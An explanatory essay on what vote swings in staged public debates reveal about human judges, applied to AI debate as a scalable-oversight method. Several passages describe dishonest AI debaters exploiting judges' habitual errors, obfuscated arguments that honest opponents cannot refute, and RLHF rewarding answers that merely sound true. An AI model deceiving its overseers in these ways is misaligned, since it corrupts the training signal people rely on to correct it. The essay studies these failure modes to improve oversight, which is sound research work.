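# What public debate vote swings reveal about human judges in AI debate oversight

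## How staged debates and AI debates are decided

In a staged debate, speakers argue in public over a fixed statement, called the motion, and an audience votes on it. In the usual "Oxford style", two teams argue for and against the motion, the audience votes before and after the debate, and the team that gains more support wins. AI debate adapts this format to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right. The judge is a person or, sometimes, a weaker AI model. Developers use the judge's verdicts to train the systems.

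Whether AI debate works depends heavily on how well people judge an argument between two skilled opponents. Organizers of staged debates have had large audiences vote on such arguments for about twenty years and have kept the votes. But nobody designed these debates to test judges, and their rules differ from those of AI debate at nearly every step.

### Staged debates

Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate, began in 2006. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, collected the transcripts and votes of 108 of its debates from 2006 to 2015. Each team has two or three experts on the subject. Every speaker first gives a seven-minute opening. The teams then spend about thirty minutes attacking each other's points and taking questions from the moderator and the audience, after which every speaker gives a two-minute closing. With two speakers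 a side, this takes a little over an hour, and the speakers in an average debate say about 12,800 words. The timings vary somewhat, and the openings lasted six minutes in a 2017 debate whose transcript Open to Debate has published.

Audience members first vote for the motion, against it or undecided. According to Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*, the organisers keep this first tally secret until the end. After the closing remarks the audience votes again. What counts is the vote swing, the change in a side's share of the votes from the first ballot to the second, in percentage points. If F and A are the shares for and against, the side for the motion wins when

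F(after) − F(before) > A(after) − A(before)

and the side against it wins when the inequality runs the other way. This is the swing rule. The 2017 debate, on the motion "Give Trump a Chance", makes a simple example. Before it 27 percent of the audience were for the motion, 43 percent against and 30 percent undecided; afterwards 22 percent were for and 72 percent against. The side for the motion had a swing of −5 points and the side against it +29, so the side against won. It also had the majority, but the rule does not require one. The moderator, John Donvan, warned the audience beforehand that the team with more votes at the end could lose to a team that had moved more people.

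In February 2019, a debater won on vote swing with less than a third of the final vote. IBM's AI system, Project Debater, faced the champion debater Harish Natarajan in front of about 800 people, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. BusinessWorld's *AI takes on debate champion in first public debate* describes the event as following the Intelligence Squared format, with polls before and after. The speeches were shorter than usual, with four minutes for the opening, four for rebuttal and two for a summary (Carville and Kahn, 2019, *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*). Natarajan argued against subsidies for preschools and won because support for his side rose from 13 to 30 percent (Synced, 2019). Yet almost 60 percent of the audience said that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, compared with 20 percent for Natarajan.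 People can evidently learn more from one side while moving toward the other, and the swing rule measures only the change in votes.

Other series count votes a little differently. The Soho Forum's app, according to *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, discards the vote of anyone who votes only once. The question put to voters is also sometimes unclear. In 2017 Donvan introduced the second ballot as a way to learn "which side you feel has argued the best", and then told people to press one if they agreed with the motion. Those are different questions, because a listener could think the side for the motion argued better and still disagree with the motion.

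Most motions concern policy or values, and the organisers choose them so that both sides have a respectable case. In a 2026 interview, WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*, Donvan said that many of the debates come down to a trade-off, and the host, Brian Lehrer, praised the series for not pitting lies against truth. This fits the founder's aim of letting audiences hear the other side's good-faith reasons. But after a typical debate nobody can say which side was right, or whether the audience moved toward the truth. The vote also has few practical consequences. The series dropped it for a while around the pandemic and brought it back partly because the moderator and his colleagues missed the energy of speakers competing for it.

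### The AI debate game

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. But raters who cannot tell a true answer from a false one will reward answers that merely sound true. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work in such cases.

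Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The judge's instruction might be to favour the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each agent's only goal is to win.

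In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person asks where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first agent points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first agent has no further answer, Bali wins. Neither agent mentioned beaches, flight prices or Alaska's summer weather, and Irving and colleagues argue that they did not need to. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show anyone. If both agents are strong and each picks the line most likely to win, the single path they follow is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two masters is evidence about which opening move was better.

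A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, supports this picture. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a fast program H that judges a question q. Alone, H can settle only problems that are easy to compute (the class P). If an agent may offer it a proof x to check, H can settle problems whose solutions are easy to verify (NP). If an opponent may then reply with an objection y, the first agent wins when

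∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, when some opening statement survives every possible reply. With more alternating turns the game reaches PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. One agent states the total and also the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first agent then splits that half, and so on. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers shrinks to a single number in about a hundred steps, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number for primality.

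The theorem assumes perfect play and states that a suitable judge can be chosen for each problem in the class, but not that a person is a suitable judge. For people, the proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training will favour honest agents. They treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. One known difficulty is that a dishonest debater can sometimes quickly produce an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find in any reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this problem of obfuscated arguments a major obstacle for the theory.

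In AI debate, the verdict serves mainly as a training signal and only secondarily as an answer to the question. Beth Barnes, who ran trials of debate rules with human players, explained on the AI safety research podcast AXRP that a single transcript proves little, since the losing debater may have missed the best objection. The hope is that after many rounds of training on verdicts, the model will give correct answers because incorrect ones lose. People cannot judge every round, so another model learns to imitate their verdicts, supplies most of the reward, and is updated as the debates change. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. A mistake by a staged-debate audience affects only the result of that debate, whereas AI debaters learn to exploit mistakes that judges make habitually during training.

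### Why the judge matters

Irving and colleagues worried from the start about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. If an agent opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, its opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) focuses on the judge and describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias may reach better conclusions than they could alone, while a judge who welcomes statements that flatter the bias will train debaters to supply them. Irving and Askell's intuition is that there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, but they did not know which side people fall on.

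"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed running experiments before AI systems could hold such debates, with people as both debaters and judges. Each experiment would test one question: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The question is about the winning strategy because honest debaters might beat clumsy liars and still lose to practised ones. For the test to be useful, the experimenters must know the right answer, the wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge must also be able to check some facts, and the debaters' voices or hesitations should not reveal who is lying. Staged debates usually fail the first condition, and live speech makes the last one hard to meet.

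The 2019 essay describes an informal trial in which two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson who had little chance to interrupt. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert never learned of the misunderstanding, and so never corrected it. In the next trial the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge of that debate picked the honest expert. Researchers still want such experiments. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, draws on the essay, and its questions include whether pooling several judges or giving them more time reduces systematic error, meaning mistakes that judges make in the same direction.

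How much staged debates can add to this is open to dispute. Irving and colleagues considered adversarial debates between people, especially legal argument, a useful analogy. Barnes said that she had once found AI debate unpromising "given how dismal political debate is", but later gave that less weight because few people have tried to design debate rules for truthfulness. AI also allows rules that no human event could adopt. For example, a developer can save a copy of a debater from early in the exchange and question it later to check whether its answers stay consistent. Barnes's point limits what a bad record in staged debates can prove about a well-designed protocol, but it applies less to findings about the listeners, since people judge in both settings.

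### Consultancy and truth advantage

A judge who gets the right answer after a debate may have needed only the information in it, not the debaters' arguments against each other. To separate the two, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced a comparison condition called consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One expert, the consultant, argues to the judge for one answer, which is correct half the time, and has no opponent. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single adviser knows more than the judge and may be arguing for a falsehood.

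In their protocol, the question concerns a science-fiction story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The debaters write turns of at most 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from the story. A consultant gets twice as much space per turn, so that the judge sees the same amount of argument per round in both conditions. The judge can ask questions, states a probability for each answer after every round, and decides when to stop. The score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50 percent scores −1, one who is 90 percent sure of the right answer scores −0.15, and one who is 90 percent sure of the wrong answer scores −3.3. The scoring therefore penalizes overconfidence heavily, while members of a debate audience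 face no penalty for it.

Later experiments vary the comparison between debate and consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) runs every consultancy twice, once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one-sided speeches for both answers together but no rebuttals. Any gap between double consultancy and debate therefore measures the effect of rebuttal. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is closest to the staged format because its judges record a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the exchange.

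Truth advantage is how much more often a debater wins because its answer is correct, other things being equal. If equally able debaters are randomly assigned sides, a judge who cannot tell which answer is correct will pick it half the time, and a truth advantage raises that rate. The "liar" in these experiments is the debater with the answer that the key marks as wrong.

In the first measurement, by Irving and colleagues, both debaters and the judge were programs. The debaters, one honest and one lying, saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, an image classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the games. Without that commitment, the honest player won 74.4 percent overall, 81.5 percent when moving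 second and 67.4 percent when moving first. That gap is an order effect, a change in the verdict that comes only from the order of play. The liar could not show false pixels, so the game favors honesty much more than an argument in words does.

Other factors are harder to hold equal when humans judge debates written in ordinary prose. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits. They gave a rhetorical device sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect, so that they could separate the device's effect on judges from the effect of the truth. These effects can't be separated in a staged policy debate, where a swing of 29 points may reflect better evidence, better speakers or a motion that favored the winning side.

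| | Staged debate | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of voters | An audience, often in the hundreds | Usually one judge per debate in interactive experiments; several may read a finished transcript |
| Spoken or written | Spoken, live, with visible speakers | Usually written, in short turns |
| Subject | A motion, mostly on policy or values | Usually a question with two competing answers |
| Answer key | Rarely | Yes in most experiments; no in the intended use |
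| Use of the verdict | Names a winner by the swing rule | Measures judges' accuracy in experiments; supplies the reward in training |
| Debaters trained on the verdict | No | Yes in the proposal; many experiments use people or models without such training |

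## What a vote swing measures

The swing rule gives a team no credit for support it had before the debate. Without that correction, the audience's prior beliefs would decide most debates. O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* scored 88 Intelligence Squared US debates by the final vote alone, and with a few exceptions, the side that started ahead won. Subtracting the first vote removes this advantage, but it also handicaps the more popular side, which has fewer people left to win over. Part of a vote swing can therefore reflect how much support each side started with rather than how well it argued.

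### Equal persuasion, unequal swings

Let F, A and U be the shares of the audience that start for the motion, against it and undecided. Suppose the two teams argue equally well, in the sense that each converts the same share c of the other's supporters, and suppose the undecided split evenly. Then

F(after) = F − cF + cA + U/2

A(after) = A − cA + cF + U/2

The swing for the motion is c(A − F) + U/2 and the swing against it is c(F − A) + U/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives

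swing for − swing against = 2c(A − F)

When each side converts the same share, c, of the other's supporters and the undecided split evenly, the undecided don't affect the margin and the side that started with less support wins. For example, an audience might begin 60 percent for the motion, 30 percent against and 10 percent undecided, with c at 10 percent. The side for the motion loses 6 points to its opponents, gains 3 from them and gains 5 from the undecided, ending at 62 percent. The side against loses 3, gains 6 and gains 5, ending at 38 percent. The swings are +2 and +8, so the less popular side wins by 6 points although both teams persuaded equally well. To tie, the more popular side would have to convert opponents at twice the other side's rate, because it has half as many to convert.

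The handicap grows with the size of the lead and with how readily audience members change their votes. If c is 20 percent, the same starting vote produces a gap of 12 points. If c is 10 percent and the audience starts at 45 percent for, 35 percent against and 20 percent undecided, the gap is only 2 points.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI debate experiment in which judges answer before and after the debate. Suppose 80 percent of the judges start with the correct answer and each debater converts 10 percent of the other's supporters. Accuracy then falls to 74 percent. The honest debater must convert opponents at four times the dishonest debater's rate to keep accuracy at 80 percent. Accuracy can therefore fall among judges who started out mostly right even if they find both debaters equally convincing, or find the honest one somewhat more convincing.

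Economists who study advertising and news media use a measure that avoids this problem. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines the persuasion rate as the fraction of people who act as a message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. An average effect can be small either because few people were open to persuasion or because the message convinced few of those who were (*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, 2024). A vote swing does not separate these two causes either. The share c comes closer to the persuasion rate, but a staged debate has no comparison group of people who skipped it, so nobody knows how the audience would have voted an hour later without hearing the speeches.

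The reported size of a vote swing depends on the base used to calculate it. In 2022 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on the motion that people should not trust mainstream media. The share of the audience opposing the motion fell from 52 to 33 percent, a drop of 19 points, according to The Varsity (2022). TheBlaze reported a "vote gain of 39%" for the winners, apparently by dividing the 19 points by the 48 percent who had supported the motion at the start. Dividing by the 52 percent who were available to convert gives 37 percent. The handicap explains very little of this result because the sides began only 4 points apart. With c at 10 percent, the handicap is less than one point, while the two sides' swings differed by 38 points.

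### Who moved

The totals that a moderator reads out can also hide how many people changed their votes. In Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*, Donvan gave figures for individual voters after a debate on whether Western democracy is threatening suicide. Eight percent of the audience switched from for to against, and another 8 percent switched the other way. These switches cancelled out, so the result depended on the undecided, whose share fell from 28 to 6 percent as most of them joined the side for the motion. At least 38 percent of the audience changed their vote, but the swing didn't reflect the 16 percent who changed sides.

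A transition table records these movements by showing what share of each starting group ended up in each final group. Organisers can make one only if they can match each person's two votes. Intelligence Squared US has published such figures for its debates since 2012, and O'Connell used them to check whether the winners had been more persuasive.

The clearest case is a June 2018 debate on the motion "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous". In the Open to Debate transcript, Donvan announces that the side for the motion went from 57 to 56 percent and the side against from 25 to 35, and declares the side against the winner. The table below shows how votes changed among 100 typical members of that audience. O'Connell gives the percentages for people who moved to a side, and the other cells are approximations derived from the totals.

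| Before the debate | For afterwards | Against afterwards | Undecided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 for | 38 (67%) | 15 (26%) | 4 (7%) |
| 25 against | 11 (44%) | 14 (56%) | 0 |
| 18 undecided | 7 (39%) | 6 (33%) | 5 (28%) |
| Total | 56 | 35 | 9 |

The side for the motion lost the debate even though it persuaded a larger share of the people it could win over. It converted 44 percent of its opponents, lost 26 percent of its supporters to the other side, and did slightly better among the undecided. But it started with 57 supporters and only 25 opponents, so it lost 15 people to the other side and gained 11 from it.

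O'Connell proposes a second scoring method to catch such cases. It compares the share of the other side's supporters that each side converts and the share of undecided voters that each side attracts. A side wins only if it leads on both measures. In six of the 88 debates, this method and the swing rule produce opposite winners.

| Motion | Winner by the swing rule | Winner by shares converted | Swing for | Swing against | Start: for / against / undecided |
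|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GOP Must Seize the Center or Die (2013) | Against | For | +2 | +14 | 63 / 14 / 23 |
| Safe Spaces Are Dangerous (2018) | Against | For | −1 | +10 | 57 / 25 / 18 |
| Preserve Net Neutrality (2018) | Against | For | 0 | +8 | 60 / 23 / 17 |
| Break Up the Big Banks (2013) | Against | For | +13 | +20 | 35 / 19 / 46 |
| Legalize Assisted Suicide (2014) | Against | For | +4 | +11 | 63 / 11 / 26 |
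| Cutting the Pentagon's Budget Is a Gift to Our Enemies (2013) | For | Against | +9 | +8 | 20 / 58 / 22 |

In all six reversals, the swing rule favoured the side that started with less support, as expected from the formula. The swings were nearly tied in the Pentagon debate but differed by 7 to 12 points in the other five. The two methods rarely contradicted each other, with six reversals in 88 debates.

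Shares converted may not be a fairer measure. O'Connell found that under this second method a side that starts with at least half the vote nearly always wins, so it may be biased the other way. One possible reason is that some people vote almost at random. Suppose a fraction of the audience would land on either side in proportion to its popularity on each ballot. With 57 percent for and 25 percent against, these voters would leave the smaller camp at 2.3 times the rate at which they leave the larger one, because more of them land on the popular side each time. Equal numbers would cross in each direction, so the result under the swing rule would correctly be a tie, but shares converted would make the popular side look far more persuasive than it was.

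An evenly matched debate can thus reasonably mean one with equal persuasion or one with random voting, and the two ideas favour different rules. In the "Trigger Warning" debate, the ratio of the two conversion shares was 1.7 (44 percent to 26), which falls between the 1.0 that equal persuasion would produce and the 2.3 that random voting would produce, so the votes alone cannot show which team argued better.

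The organisation's averages don't help much, because it has published several different ones. Open to Debate (2023) announced that on average 32 percent of the audience had changed "from one side to the other", but later in the same announcement described them only as people who change their mind. Open to Debate's chief executive, Clea Conner, said in PCMA's *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement* that 47 percent shifted their opinion and another 39 percent changed sides. In the two debates above, 16 and 26 percent changed sides, so 32 percent seems more plausible if it includes undecided people who picked a side.

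### Is there a pull toward an even split?

If the popular side regularly loses ground, debates should tend to bring audiences closer to an even split. Robin Hanson suspected this after debating a fellow economist, Bryan Caplan. The audience strongly favoured Caplan's position before the debate and favoured it less afterwards. Hanson tallied the results of 27 Intelligence Squared US debates and reported in *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, that the side with less initial support "almost always gains a lot". He concluded that a side that is ahead should avoid debating.

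Gaining votes is a weak test, however, because the undecided group usually shrinks, so both sides can gain. In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), Alex Tabarrok plotted Hanson's data as shares of the decided vote only and still found that the side starting below half tended to gain share.

Drutman, a political scientist at the think tank New America, analysed a much larger sample in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2016), hosted on the organiser's website. It covers all 119 debates that the series had held since 2006. He also used decided votes, and found an average shift of 10.3 points toward the winner. This average would be above zero even if votes moved at random, since the winner is the side that gained. The differences between subjects are more informative. The median shift was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. Drutman suggests that audiences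 know least about scientific subjects and have few party positions to guide them. The pull against the favourite was also strongest on science and technology. It was much weaker on politics and economics, where a popular position was about as likely to gain support as an unpopular one.

O'Connell's results are even more mixed. Most sides in his 88 debates began with between 20 and 50 percent of the vote, and within that range he saw no clear bias in who won. But in the seven debates where the side for the motion began with at least 60 percent, the side against won six. Three of those six wins are among the reversals in the table above. He saw no such pattern when the side against began far ahead, and the formula doesn't explain that difference.

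O'Connell also compared the 11 debates in which the side for the motion began with at least 55 percent of the vote to the other debates. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the rank order of two sets of numbers, gave a probability of 0.42 percent that the change in the "for" vote would differ this much between the groups by chance. He warns against relying on this result because he chose the 55 percent line after looking at the data, and because the 11 debates may differ from the others in other ways, such as the number of undecided voters.

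Hanson saw a nearly universal pull toward the middle, Drutman saw one that depends on the subject, and O'Connell saw one only when the side for the motion started far ahead. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose an audience starts at 50 for, 20 against and 30 undecided, nobody changes sides, and the undecided split evenly. The final vote is 65 to 35, and because both sides gained 15 points, the debate is a tie under the swing rule. On Hanson's measure, the less popular side has gained a lot. On the measure that Tabarrok and Drutman used, the favourite has dropped from 71 percent of the decided vote to 65. Both measures would show a pull toward the middle even though nobody changed sides.

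O'Connell's comparison, the most direct evidence on the swing rule, supports only the modest claim that the rule handicaps a side that starts far ahead and has no obvious bias in the ordinary range. The handicap can still be large relative to a typical result. In the earlier example of 60, 30 and 10, equal persuasion moves the decided vote by 4.7 points, nearly half of Drutman's average shift.

A favourite can still win the larger swing. In a 2016 debate at Yale on the motion that free speech is threatened on campus, the favourite's share rose from 49 to 66 percent while its opponents' fell from 27 to 25 percent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Intelligence Squared debate* called this a rout, noting that both sides gain from the undecided in most of the series' debates. The favourite also won the 2017 debate on giving Trump a chance.

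### Why the less popular side gains

The simplest explanation, which the formula expresses, is that the less popular side has more people to convert. Tabarrok considered a version in which 10 percent of each group change their minds, but doubted it because opinion in the world at large doesn't drift toward even splits, and people do reach agreement on some questions. If each side always converted the same share of the other's supporters, enough debates would bring any audience to 50–50 whatever the merits. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked why a position that deserves 90 percent support shouldn't convince nine people for every one it loses. Equal conversion therefore poorly describes debates in which one side is plainly right, but it may still fairly describe debates on motions that organisers choose because both sides have a good case.

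Tabarrok also raised the possibility that the larger side has weaker adherents. He had started from the idea that new information should not push a rational person's belief in a predictable direction, and inferred that an audience split 30 to 70 should, on average, stay there. But a ballot records only which side a person is on, not how firmly. If 60 people lean slightly toward a motion and 40 are nearly certain it is wrong, a good discussion will change the votes of some of the 60 and hardly any of the 40, so the majority will shrink even though every listener has reasoned well.

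Hanson himself guessed that the cause was airtime. A minority view gets a small part of the public conversation outside the hall but exactly half of a long and prominent argument in a debate, which may make it seem more nearly equal in merit. In Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, Caplan suspects that the arguments that win votes are those a listener has rarely heard, grasps at once and finds appealing, since the first vote already reflects the familiar ones. Either mechanism would have the most effect on unfamiliar subjects, which fits Drutman's finding about science and technology. But the formula fits that finding too, because audiences that know little about a subject probably have a higher c.

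Sympathy for the underdog is harder to reconcile with the format of these debates. A reader pointed out to Hanson that an audience can favour the underdog only if it knows which side that is. The first tally stays secret until the end, so listeners would have to guess from applause or from what they know about the city.

Transition tables can help distinguish some of these explanations. If the less popular side gains only because it has more people to convert, the two sides should convert similar shares of their opponents. If it also benefits from airtime, sympathy or soft support, it should convert a larger share than the other side does. O'Connell found instead that when the side for the motion began with high support, it tended to convert a larger share of its opponents and lose a smaller share of its own voters. This counts against unpopular positions having an additional advantage with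 listeners, although random voting would push the figures in the same direction and could mask a small advantage. The best-supported explanation for the losses of sides that start far ahead is that they have fewer people to convert than their opponents do.

Caplan gave the strongest form of this explanation just after winning a debate under the swing rule. He called the rule deeply flawed because a person who defends a position that nobody holds at the start "cannot lose". That is strictly true only if nobody is undecided. When some people are undecided, a side that goes from 0 to 5 percent can lose to one that goes from 60 to 90.

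### Insincere, misread and missing votes

Tabarrok thought it was a mistake to take the first vote at face value, as the analysis above does. His preferred explanation for Hanson's data was that many people who vote "undecided" are lying. In one debate, 30 percent of the audience claimed to have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. He found it hard to believe that so many people had heard nothing convincing in the previous ten years and that most of them then made up their minds in one evening.

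Some fall in the number of undecided voters is expected, because someone who is exactly torn and then hears relevant arguments ought to end up leaning one way. The size of the fall is odd, but outright lying is only one explanation for it. Another reader of Hanson's post suggested that people may follow a convention of appearing open-minded before they have heard the arguments, and that holders of unpopular views might be especially likely to say they are undecided. If they do, undecided voters should move toward the less popular side on the second ballot. In the "Trigger Warning" debate they moved slightly toward the favourite, and across the debates O'Connell found no clear relation between a side's starting support and how the undecided moved. Many first votes of "undecided" may be insincere, but the records don't show that they consistently help the less popular side.

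People can also vote sincerely but misunderstand the motion. Caplan once argued for the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere" before a New York audience. He reported in Bet On It's *Debate Results* that his side lost 4 points and the other side gained 28. He argues in Econlib (2013) that many people first voted "metaphorically", supporting the motion because they thought of themselves as friendly to immigration, and then noticed during the debate that it called for open borders. If he is right, the debate taught them what the motion meant without changing their views on immigration. Caplan concedes that this explanation suits him and that his only evidence is that his own teammate fits the description. The explanation is still plausible for any motion that is more radical than it sounds.

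Voters can easily manipulate a swing by voting for the other side on the first ballot and for their own side on the second, which counts as a conversion. Epstein, the director of the Soho Forum, acknowledges this but believes that most people don't do it, and that those who do tend to cancel out because both sides have them. He treats any margin under 5 percent as a dead heat, and 14 of the Forum's first 60 debates had margins that small. Before one debate on 8 December, the negative side had published a post proposing that its supporters game the vote, and it won by 2.43 points. Epstein has no evidence that the post changed the result, but the Forum labels the result "open to question" on its website.

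A few strategic voters could have produced a margin of 2.43 points. Each one subtracts one vote from the other side's swing and adds one to their own side's, so the gap between the swings moves by two votes. The margin therefore requires only about 1.2 percent of the voters, or between two and three people in an audience of 200. Even Epstein's 5 percent threshold can be reached if 2.5 percent of the audience cheat for the same side. A transition table can't be used to detect them, because strategic voters appear in it as converts.

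Voters who leave early can change the result without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 400 people vote at the start, 240 for, 120 against and 40 undecided, and then 40 supporters of the motion go home. Support falls from 60 to 55.6 percent and opposition rises from 30 to 33.3 percent, so the side against wins by almost 8 points. The Soho Forum prevents this by discarding the votes of people who vote only once. Nothing suggests that supporters of one side usually leave sooner, so drop-out probably makes results noisier without favoring either side. The count can also be wrong. In 2018 the Munk Debates used electronic voting for the first time and announced on stage that Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, had won, then had to correct the result, as HuffPost Canada (2018) reported.

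Random error in the first vote also creates a spurious negative correlation between a side's first tally and its swing, as it does whenever a change is compared with its starting value. A side whose first tally is too high by accident will tend to fall on the second ballot. Misread motions and strategic votes can have the same effect, because they inflate one side's first tally and then disappear. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes how error in first measurements once made blood-pressure drugs seem more potent in patients with very high readings. The same problem may explain some of the apparent pull toward the middle in the Hanson and Drutman charts, but nobody has estimated how much.

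### Whether the change lasts

Most of these doubts would be easier to settle if organisers polled the same people again later, as one of Hanson's readers proposed in 2009. The reader argued that people are mostly confused straight after a debate between two able speakers, and answer as though asked which side's arguments they remember best. A poll a week or a month later would show how far their opinions had moved and help distinguish people who had changed their minds from those who were only briefly impressed.

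No staged-debate series appears to have published such a follow-up. Penn Today's *Debate doesn't have to be divisive* reports that the psychologist Adam Grant has been working with Open to Debate on new ways to measure how debate opens minds, which may eventually fill part of the gap.

The closest evidence comes from election debates, and it suggests that people can judge one side the winner without changing their own position. In 2016 the organisers of Intelligence Squared US had an audience watch Hillary Clinton debate Donald Trump and vote on who had won. Open to Debate reported a 44 percent increase in votes for Clinton, yet apparently nobody in the room changed their intended vote in the election. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed earlier research on televised presidential debates and found that even the upper bounds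 on their persuasive effect are modest. However, voters in a presidential election have usually heard about the candidates for months, and an audience hearing about an unfamiliar technology for the first time may have much less prior knowledge to rely on.

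## Debates in which the claims could be checked

A lasting change of mind can still be a mistake, and most motions have no known answer to check it against. A few debates, however, have depended partly on claims that scientists can check. Like medical case reports of single patients, these debates can show that something happens but not how often, and they seldom isolate the cause.

### Global warming

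On 14 March 2007, Intelligence Squared US held a debate in New York on the motion "Global warming is not a crisis". Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at MIT, argued for it with Philip Stott, a biogeographer from the University of London, and the novelist Michael Crichton. Three climate scientists argued against it: Brenda Ekwurzel of the Union of Concerned Scientists, Gavin Schmidt of NASA and Richard Somerville of the University of California, San Diego.

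According to Henican's *The climate's just perfect for a debate* (2007), 30 percent of the audience were for the motion before the debate, 57 percent were against it and 13 percent were undecided. Afterwards, 46 percent were for it, 42 percent against and 12 percent undecided. The side for the motion won by 31 points, because its share rose by 16 points and the other side's fell by 15. If each side had converted 10 percent of the other's supporters, the winning side's smaller starting share would explain only about 5 of those 31 points.

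The two ballots probably didn't come from the same people. *The East Side Debate* gives the vote shares to two decimal places, and May (2021), a blogger sceptical of mainstream climate science, puts the hall's capacity at 258. In a hall of that size, only one set of head counts fits each result: 49 for the motion, 94 against and 21 undecided before the debate, and 104, 95 and 26 after it. So 61 more people voted after the debate than before it, and the number against did not fall. If the extra voters had held the same mix of opinions as the initial voters and nobody had been persuaded, about 129 people would have voted against at the end. Only 95 did, so a real shift is likely, but its size is uncertain.

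The speakers disagreed about less than the motion suggests. In his opening statement, quoted in *Standing the Heat* (Antle, 2007), Crichton granted that the globe is warming, that the greenhouse effect is real and that people are adding carbon dioxide to the air. Most of the evening was about the value of quick, aggressive emissions cuts, according to *Global Meltdown* (Revkin, 2007).

Some of the winning side's claims were wrong. Schmidt's *Adventures on the East Side* (2007), written the day after the debate, reports that Lindzen called the effect of carbon dioxide trivial and argued that warming had stopped in 1998, while Stott presented cosmic rays as the next big thing in climate science. Schmidt adds that even Crichton later admitted the 1998 argument was lame. Later temperature records show that warming did not stop in 1998. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *2025 set to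 be second or third warmest year on record* (2025) reports that the years from 2015 to 2025 were the eleven warmest in 176 years of records. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at 1.43 °C above the average for 1850–1900. Forster and colleagues' *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) estimates that human activity had caused 1.37 °C of warming by that year and was adding 0.27 °C per decade. Those estimates rule out a trivial human effect and leave little warming for cosmic rays to explain.

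Whether warming is a "crisis" depends partly on values. Somerville told the audience that the word meant "a crucial or decisive moment, a turning point", not a catastrophe. Crichton replied that 30,000 people a day were dying of the diseases of poverty and that the world preferred to look a hundred years ahead. A listener could accept all of the scientists' findings and still vote for the motion because poverty seemed more urgent. David Roberts, who wanted the scientists to win, conceded in Grist that "crisis" mixes fact with value judgment and that the motion was therefore not a scientific question. The final vote can't be marked right or wrong, but the debate does show that a team can make false claims in front of three experts in the field and still win by a wide margin.

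A sequel in January 2009 suggests that the false claims may not have mattered much. The motion was "Major reductions in carbon emissions are not worth the money", and the organisers presented it as accepting human-caused warming. Bjørn Lomborg, who opened for the motion, said that global warming was real and man-made. According to Open to Debate's transcript, support rose from 16 to 42 percent, while opposition fell from 49 to 48 and the undecided from 35 to 10. The critics of climate policy gained 26 points, 10 more than in 2007, while conceding the basic science. Arguments about cost and priorities can evidently move such an audience without false claims about temperature. The comparison is loose, because only Stott spoke at both events and the second motion was vague. In *Up Next for Debate* (2008), Revkin had asked beforehand how large a "major" reduction was.

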